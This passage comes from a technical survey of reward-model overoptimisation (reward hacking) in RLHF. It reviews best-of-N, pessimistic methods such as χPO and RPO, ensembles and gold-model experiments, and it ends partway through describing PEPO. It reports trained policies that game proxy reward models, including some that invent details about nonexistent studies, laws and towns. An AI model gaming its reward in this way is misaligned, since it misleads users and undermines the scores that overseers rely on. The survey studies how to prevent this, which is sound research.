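where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses below the threshold get no probability, and above it the weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially as under a KL penalty.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the λ at which the average of w(y) over these responses is 1.
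3. Calculate M, the weight that a response with the highest possible reward would receive.
4. Go through a fresh batch of N responses in order, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one further draw from the reference policy.

In the example with A, B and C, setting β = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 0.38 and M ≈ 12.4. The sampler always rejects A, accepts B 19% of the time and always accepts C. It accepts about one draw in 12, so 64 draws are nearly always enough. The resulting policy returns B 94% of the time and C 6%, for a true reward of 0.47. As N grows, the sampler gets closer to this policy, whereas the true reward of best-of-N falls to nearly zero.

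The choice of β still matters. We calculate that β = 0.2 would raise the true reward to 0.49, while any β below 0.0025 would make the policy always give C.

### Why the penalty counts as pessimism

The guarantee follows from a short argument. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the fitted reward of any policy π exceeds its true reward by at most √(C_π · ε²). This is never more than β · C_π/2 + ε²/(2β), so

true reward of π ≥ E[r̂(x, y)] − β · C_π/2 − ε²/(2β).

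The right-hand side differs from the χ² objective only by a constant. Maximising the objective therefore maximises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward, which is the principle behind pessimistic MLE as well. Comparing this minimum for the learned policy and for any other policy, with coefficient C, gives

shortfall ≤ √(C · ε²) + β · C/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C, the total is 2√(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example with β = 0.05, the shortfall compared with always giving B is 0.03, and the bound is 0.23.

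Approximating the policy by sampling adds only constant factors if N is at least of order √C/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about 1/ε samples to reach the ideal rate. Simulating the KL-penalised policy in the same way would take about exp(1/β) samples.

They call the method *scaling-monotonic* because the bound holds for every sufficiently large N. Actual performance may still fall as N grows if it starts above the bound. The best β also depends on each prompt's C and ε, which a developer doesn't know.

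### Experiments with mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (primary-school mathematics problems), on harder problems from the MATH dataset, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference policy, Mistral-7B, with N = 8,192.

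| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with OASST, the smallest reward model, but reduced the gain by a sixth with ARMO-RM, the largest. On one GSM8K prompt that the team examined closely, ARMO-RM scored the best correct answer above every wrong one. In such a case, a large N is safe and a penalty for uncertainty only reduces the gain.

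The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the team reported results for its best β but fixed N at a large value for best-of-N. They found that the two methods performed similarly when N was well tuned. They attribute this to the binary rewards, since C and C_∞ are equal when the comparison policy is spread over the correct answers. A small trial on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge open-ended answers, was too noisy to show a difference between the methods. The experiments confirm that best-of-N can overoptimise, but they do not test its slower rate, which requires C and C_∞ to differ.

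### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Block is an author of both papers. The second one changes three definitions:

| | Huang, Block and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Mean true reward | Win rate against the reference policy, with ties counted as half |
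| Reward-model error | Mean squared error, ε² | Share of pairs ordered wrongly, ε_pw, with a mistake about a tie counted as half |
| Coverage | Average probability ratio, C | Probability lost when ratios are capped at M, written E_M |

Sriraman and Block argue that a numerical true reward may have little meaning, because reward models learn from comparisons and evaluators often report win rates. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response returned. Neither squared error nor ordering error bounds the other. If many responses are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors in their scores can put many pairs in the wrong order.

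Ignoring logarithms, their upper bound on the shortfall in win rate is N · ε_pw + E_N. To prove it, they first cap the comparison policy's probability ratios, which lowers its win rate by at most the probability removed. Rejection sampling can imitate the capped policy with N draws, and best-of-N returns a response from the same draws that scores at least as high. Best-of-N raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of N, so wrongly ordered pairs add at most N · ε_pw to the shortfall.

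They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-N with the right N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the reward model orders typical pairs well and performance is measured by win rate.

The choice of N is still essential. In the example with A, B and C, ε_pw is only 0.7%, but best-of-1,000 has a win rate of 31% against the reference policy, compared with 78% for best-of-9.

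Sriraman and Block therefore add a regularised variant. It draws N responses, keeps the top N/M by score and returns one of them at random. If N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. Its bound is E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N, so the error term no longer grows with N. With M = 9, the policy in the example approaches 95.5% B and 4.5% C as N grows, which gives a true reward of 0.48.

The variant needs no threshold calculation or rejection sampling, but a developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block prove that on some problems the χ² policy's win-rate shortfall, even with the best β, is arbitrarily many times larger than their variant's, but they report no experiments. Pessimistic versions of best-of-N can also lower the scores themselves, an approach related to the one in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

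### When the size of a mistake matters

If every answer is either right or wrong, mean reward and win rate rank policies identically, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Their conclusions differ when rewards take many values, because win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing response is.

Suppose C's true reward is −100 instead of 0. The win rate of best-of-9 falls only from 78% to 76%, but its mean true reward falls from 0.47 to −3.9, compared with −0.3 for a single draw from the reference policy. The pairwise error rises only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while the mean squared error rises from 0.005 to 51. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that, with unbounded rewards, a small pairwise error cannot limit the loss in mean reward for any method.

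Mean reward is thus the better measure when rare responses could do serious harm, and win rate is adequate when losing responses are all about equally bad. However, the guarantee for mean reward requires the reward model to measure accurately how harmful those rare responses are. Comparisons provide little information about this, because labellers almost always reject a much worse response, whether it is worse by 10 or by 100.

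## Experiments that measure true quality during optimisation

An experiment has to measure the true reward, which a proof can simply assume. Measuring it with human judges throughout a training run would take thousands of new judgements at every checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of the human labellers.

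### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues call the stand-in the *gold reward model* and the smaller model that learns from it the *proxy*. An experiment has four steps:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both responses, and the researchers record the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. They fit the proxy to these labels and optimise the policy against the proxy.
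4. At each checkpoint they score the policy's responses with both models.

The proxy learns only from the labels, just as an ordinary reward model learns only from people's choices. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimising.

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

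According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the difference in size is meant to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. We write a and b for their two fitted coefficients, because β already stands for the KL penalty:

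best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines the initial gain, and b determines how strongly overoptimisation lowers the score. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended N to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small distances.

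The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, a − 2b·d = 0 gives d = a/(2b) and a peak height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0 gives d = exp(a/b − 1) and a height of b · exp(a/b − 1).

The paper shows the fitted coefficients only as points on graphs, so the table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

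| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 8 | – | 0.67 |
| 144 | 12 | – | 0.04 |

Best-of-N peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to N ≈ 148. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. Under the formulas, whatever the coefficients, the score falls back to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

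Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike.

The second formula also describes results from methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces gold scores with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

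### What moves the peak

With 90,000 comparisons and a fixed policy size, larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends on b through an exponential, so a small change in b moves the peak a long way. In our example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 35 and raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.07.

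More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although a and b showed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Extra passes over the same data did not help. One pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.655, while four passes over 2,000 gave 0.684. Guessing gives 0.693.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

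Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Policies trained with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping early would. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

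This supports one part of Huang and colleagues' case against the KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but it did not steer these policies towards responses that the proxy scored more accurately. A well-chosen penalty can still stop the policy near the peak of true quality, but choosing it requires some measure of that quality.

### Refitting the reward model on fresh samples

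Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much fresh comparisons would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and refits the proxy before each one. If every round follows the same curve, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. In our example, four rounds would add about 1.2 to the peak of 0.9.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model supplied preferences, and the team refitted the proxy and ran PPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

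In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The most reliable version fitted the proxy to all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy each round.

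Pooling also makes the dataset four times as large by the last round, so quantity alone could explain part of the improvement. However, fitting each proxy to only the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, although the gold scores were lower than with pooling. Fresh samples therefore seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. That was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that had overoptimised early did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to responses becoming less varied after prolonged optimisation.

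### How far more comparisons go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used larger models to measure the effect of the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, for N up to 8,192.

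The peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0%, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also appeared when the team reweighted samples to imitate the KL-penalised policy, and when they added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

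They derive the formula from a model in which true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. In that model, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data part of this ceiling by only 37%. Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM) brings little further benefit, so the useful distance grows only slowly with the dataset.

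In this model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the compared pairs. In the experiment, however, the proxies scored only responses to new prompts, so their gains depended on generalisation. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, leaving that test to future work.

### Runs in which quality levelled off

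The gold score can level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, using a KL penalty of β = 0.005. They calculated the gold score by averaging the scores of two gold models with about 8 billion parameters each. The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score rose and then levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

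The drop from the peak gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations. It was 0.067 in a single exploratory run with β = 0.001, and no more than 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05. The team attributes the plateau to the KL penalty, which fits the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping. The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive, because there was one run at each of these other settings.

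The flat average also hid large changes in behaviour. When the team asked 300 factual questions, the Qwen policy answered 41% correctly before reinforcement learning and the Llama policy answered 35%. After training against a Llama proxy, they answered 21% and 2% correctly, mostly because they explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Policies trained against a Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The evaluation prompts rarely included such questions, so the damage had little effect on the average gold score.

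### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the same set-up to ask whether theory can predict what a change of reward model will do. Under the closed form for the KL-penalised policy, a small change Δr in the reward multiplies a response's probability by about 1 + (Δr − average Δr)/β. The average of any feature f, such as length or the number of headings, therefore changes by about

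Cov(f, Δr) / β,

where the covariance is over responses to the same prompt. If the new reward model raises the scores of responses with headings more than those of other responses, headings become more common. A developer can calculate this before training from samples of the current policy and the two sets of scores.

The team trained each of six already trained policies for another 200 steps with each of nine reward models, eight altered and one control, making 54 runs. They fixed their forecasts beforehand. Two of the eight alterations made response length grow out of control, and the team excluded these from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where they agreed across policies, and explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length.

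Forecasting quality was harder. Over steps 20 to 30, the covariance ranked the six alterations almost correctly by the gap between proxy and gold score, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the ranking was mostly reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. Almost all of the late change came from the gold score, as the original proxy score hardly moved. A developer who judged the alterations from a 30-step trial would have ranked them wrongly.

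The reversal did not occur when the team replaced the proxy, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with three models trained in the ordinary way on 20,000 or 80,000. The gap narrowed and the gold score rose under all three, and their order stayed the same. In exploratory analyses, the reversal was related to how far the policy had moved. A formula for small changes becomes less reliable as the policy moves further, because the policy's responses and the covariance change.

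These runs also show that real training stops well short of the policy the theory describes. With β = 0.005, the closed form predicts a coefficient of 1/β = 200, but the fitted coefficients after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. In longer runs, the response levelled off below the prediction. After the altered models raised the value of headings and lists, the response behaved as if β were about 0.003 to 0.007 larger.

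The guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove contains a factor of at least exp(1/β), which is about 10⁸⁷ at β = 0.005, so it gives no useful assurance about these runs. The mild outcomes must have another explanation, and incomplete optimisation is a plausible one.

### Thin data or a reward model of the wrong form

Zhu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues as experimental evidence for the failure in their theorem. But the theorem assumes a reward model of exactly the right form, so it concerns only *estimation error*, which comes from having too few informative comparisons and shrinks as more are collected. A fitted reward can also be wrong because of *misspecification*, which means that no reward function the model can represent matches the true one, so some error remains even with unlimited data.

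The four-response example only loosely matches the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. In the example, the argmax policy fails when the only comparison about invented citations favours the wrong response. This mistake could not occur in the experiments, where the labels always agreed with the gold score, and with error-free labels the argmax policy in the example would choose the best response. Missing comparisons can still make a proxy inaccurate without any label noise, as in Huang and colleagues' construction with two unseen responses.

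Ordinary noise in the scores cannot explain the falling curves either. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, then the average gold score always rises with the proxy score. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, it rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. A decline requires errors that behave differently, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to responses unlike those in the training data.

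Estimation error and misspecification probably both contribute. More comparisons improved the results for a proxy of fixed size, which suggests estimation error. Larger proxies did better with the same comparisons, which suggests misspecification, although a larger pretrained model may also generalise better from the same data. None of these experiments tested a proxy as large as the gold model.

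| Experiment | Gold model, parameters | Largest proxy | Comparisons used to fit a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | 3 billion | up to 90,000 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7 billion | 160 million | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70 billion | 4 billion | 600 to 300,000 |
| Wang, Du and colleagues, policy training | two of 8 billion | 1.7 billion | 3,000 or 20,000 |

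A cleaner test would give the proxy the same architecture as the gold model and increase the number of comparisons until the gold score stopped improving. Any overoptimisation that disappeared as comparisons were added would have been caused by estimation error. Repeating the test with a smaller proxy would show how much overoptimisation misspecification adds.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss do about equally well under best-of-1,000, even if they differ in size or data. This suggests that the theorem's mechanism was not the main one in these experiments, because the damaging error in Zhu and colleagues' example hardly affects held-out loss. If held-out loss does predict robustness, the errors that mattered in the experiments showed up on ordinary comparison pairs.

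### When a few errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the size of reward errors affects the KL penalty. They write the fitted reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose errors above t occur with probability 1/t² under the reference policy, and a new policy raises this to 1/t. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. By our calculation, this adds at least about 1 to the average fitted reward, with a KL divergence of 0.006. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is still at least about 1, but the divergence falls to about 0.00001. If errors above t had probability e^(−t) under the reference policy instead, raising that probability to one in a thousand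 at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of 0.99.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high fitted reward while staying as close as we like to the reference policy and having no higher true reward than it. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

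They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, despite a large KL divergence of about 13.

A heavy tail in the errors could come from either thin data or misspecification, and more comparisons would remove it only if they corrected the extreme scores. Zhu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume bounded rewards in their theorems, which excludes failures caused by heavy tails. Developers can also exclude them by capping the reward, but a bounded reward can still be wrong in the ways described above.

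### What a gold model cannot show about people

The gold model is an estimate fitted to human comparisons, so it can misjudge unusual responses. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

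These experiments can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both overrate confident answers, the gold score rises as the policy becomes more confident, and the experiment understates overoptimisation. The experiment can also overstate it if the gold model gives a low score to an unfamiliar response that people would like. The measured decline could therefore be larger or smaller than the decline that people would notice.

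Wang, Du and colleagues reduced this risk by using two gold models from different families and checking them against language-model judges from a third family. The judges agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but all these models may have learned similar biases from similar text.

A single gold score also removes disagreement between people and rules out cyclic preferences, because it places every response on one scale. These experiments therefore cannot test what happens when such cycles violate the Bradley–Terry model.

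A gold model that imitated the labellers perfectly would still not capture the difference between what they choose and what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Labellers may prefer an answer that only appears to meet their aims, and the gold model would count that answer as an improvement.

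## Experiments with pessimistic methods on language models

Nobody can run pessimistic MLE exactly on a neural reward model, so researchers have tested substitutes for its confidence set. Some train several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, while others treat a response as uncertain when the reference policy rarely produces it. In published tests, these methods degrade much less than plain DPO when training runs too long or the KL penalty is weak. Their advantage over a well-tuned baseline is smaller and less certain.

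### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting points. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores, using ensembles of three to ten models:

- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
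- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose four reward models give an unusual response scores of 4, 3, 3 and 0. The mean is 2.5, the lowest score is 0 and the variance is 3, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. An ordinary response that all four models score 2 gets 2 under every rule, so it ranks below the unusual response under the mean but above it under the other two rules.

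Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) summarise the early results in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Coste and colleagues found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for best-of-N and PPO in *Helping or Herding?*, but warned that ensemble members can share errors. They also found that using the lowest score can work worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

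None of the three rules corrects an error that all the reward models share. If all four models wrongly give a response a score of 4, the mean and the lowest score are both 4 and the variance is 0. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, reward models trained on the same data would all learn about invented citations from one label, so they would all be wrong 27% of the time, however many were trained. If each of four models had its own independent comparison, all four would be wrong only 0.5% of the time.

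### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the ensemble's distribution of scores, p, with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The lowest total of expected score and cost that the adversary can reach is

−β · log(average of exp(−r_i/β)),

where r_i is the score from model i. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

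The table applies the formula to the scores 4, 3, 3 and 0. The calculations are ours.

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | −12.50 |

The lowest score from any of the four models is 0, but at β = 0.1 the variance rule gives a score far below that. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five models, however, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

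The derivation also does not determine how much pessimism to apply. The β that limits the adversary need not equal the β in the policy's KL penalty, and the paper sets them equal only for simplicity. A developer who sets them separately has to tune the weight on the variance again.

The formula also does not justify pessimism by itself. A Bayesian reading of the same KL-penalised objective gives the formula with its signs reversed, so for normally distributed scores it *adds* the variance divided by 2β. Subtracting the variance is right only for a developer who wants protection against the worst case. The paper's argument is purely theoretical, so whether λ = 1/(2β) works well in training is still an open question.

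### Penalising the probability ratio

χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, needs no ensemble. It adds the χ² penalty described earlier to the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response one time in a million and the trained policy gives it 1% of the time, a ratio of 10,000. This response adds only 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.09 to the KL divergence, but it adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the coverage coefficient, which the χ² penalty measures.

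The method changes one line of DPO. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO represents a response's reward by β · log z, up to a constant for each prompt, and χPO uses

β · (z + log z).

The new term z comes from the χ² penalty. χPO must keep the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which makes DPO's rearrangement invalid. χPO also clips the difference between the two rewards in each pair, since z can become very large.

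Suppose the data imply a reward gap of 1 between two responses, β is 0.1, and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO then has to make the preferred response exp(10) ≈ 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. χPO has to make it z times as likely, where z + log z = 11, so z ≈ 8.8.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, χPO's target policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/β, compared with exp(1/β) under a KL penalty alone. At β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million. The χ² term that χPO adds does little to limit decreases, so χPO can still lower a response's probability by a factor of about exp(1/β).

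We apply χPO to the earlier problem, where two rare responses, a1 and a2, are missing from the data and the fitted reward model wrongly gives a2 the highest reward. The table shows the shortfall in true reward compared with always giving the safe response a0, which we calculated for n = 10,000.

| β | KL-penalised policy | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
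| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

At β = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO does slightly worse because it moves less towards a0. Its advantage is that β can be much smaller without the policy switching to the unseen response.

Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any policy with coverage coefficient C is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the reward gaps that the candidate policies imply, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy and that the candidates include the best policy under χPO's penalty. The best β depends on C, which a developer does not know. With a single β for all comparison policies, the bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

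The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 10, a value that a later experiment used. The theorem gives a reason to expect χPO to cope with poor coverage, but because this factor can be so large, it does not give a realistic estimate of how many comparisons a language model would need.

### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. The reference policy was a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. They trained each policy for one, two or four epochs at two values of β, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives win rates with standard errors.

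| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO is far more robust to a weak penalty, and with β = 0.05 it also tolerates a second epoch much better. But the first row, β = 0.05 for one epoch, is the setting that the team calls standard for DPO, and there the difference is well within the standard errors. A developer who already uses that setting would gain little or nothing in win rate.

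χPO does not remove the problem entirely either, because with β = 0.05 its win rate falls by 8.5 points between one and four epochs. The theory concerns a policy that fits its training objective as well as possible, so it does not explain all the changes that occur as training continues.

The same β also has different effects in the two methods. In the experiment, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than DPO did at the same β. Raising DPO's β from 0.005 to 0.05 increased its one-epoch win rate from 14.7% to 55.8%, but the comparison includes no larger values. To separate the type of penalty from its strength, we would need to compare the two methods at equal KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier. A clear advantage for χPO at equal divergence would show that it chooses better responses and does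 not merely stay closer to the reference policy.

### Adding a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low expected reward, and the learner chooses the best policy against it. The game replaces the strict confidence set with a trade-off between fit and pessimism.

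Under certain conditions, the game reduces to DPO with an extra supervised fine-tuning term, which trains the policy to imitate either the preferred responses in the dataset or samples from the initial model. This is the DPO+SFT method mentioned earlier, which Liu and colleagues call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

Their simplest example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the only comparison prefers a to b. The DPO loss is then

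log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

after the equal reference probabilities of a and b cancel. It is lowest when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that gives a and c half the time each therefore minimises the DPO loss, although nobody compared c with anything. Its mean true reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. The extra term rewards a high probability for a, so RPO always gives a and earns 1.

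Liu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot have the same effect as the supervised term. In DPO, the KL coefficient β changes how strongly each comparison affects the policy, whereas the supervised term can also change the direction of the update. In the three-response example, the supervised term determines where the probability taken from b goes.

Huang and colleagues object, as described earlier, that deriving the practical loss from the game requires the set of candidate reward functions to be convex, meaning that any mixture of candidates must also be a candidate. Linear reward functions satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed shape generally do not, because representing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network. The original game keeps its guarantee without convexity, so the objection applies to the version that people can train. It shows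 that the guarantee can fail, but RPO may still work well in practice.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO with the training set-ups of two openly released chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. They used the UltraFeedback preference dataset for the first and about 7,000 comparisons from another dataset for the second. They report that RPO did better than DPO on held-out data from the same source and on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. RPO also largely prevented the fall in the probability of preferred responses that they saw under DPO.

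Imitation helps only if the imitated responses are good. In the four-response example, nearly every preferred answer contains an invented citation, so a supervised loss on preferred answers would train the policy to keep inventing citations.

### Combining policies trained on separate data

χPO uses the reference policy to judge which responses the data cover. That makes sense if the reference policy wrote the compared responses, but many preference datasets contain responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes some from GPT-4, and a developer cannot obtain the probabilities that GPT-4 gave them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method for this situation called PEPO.

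PEPO works in three steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into L separate subsets.
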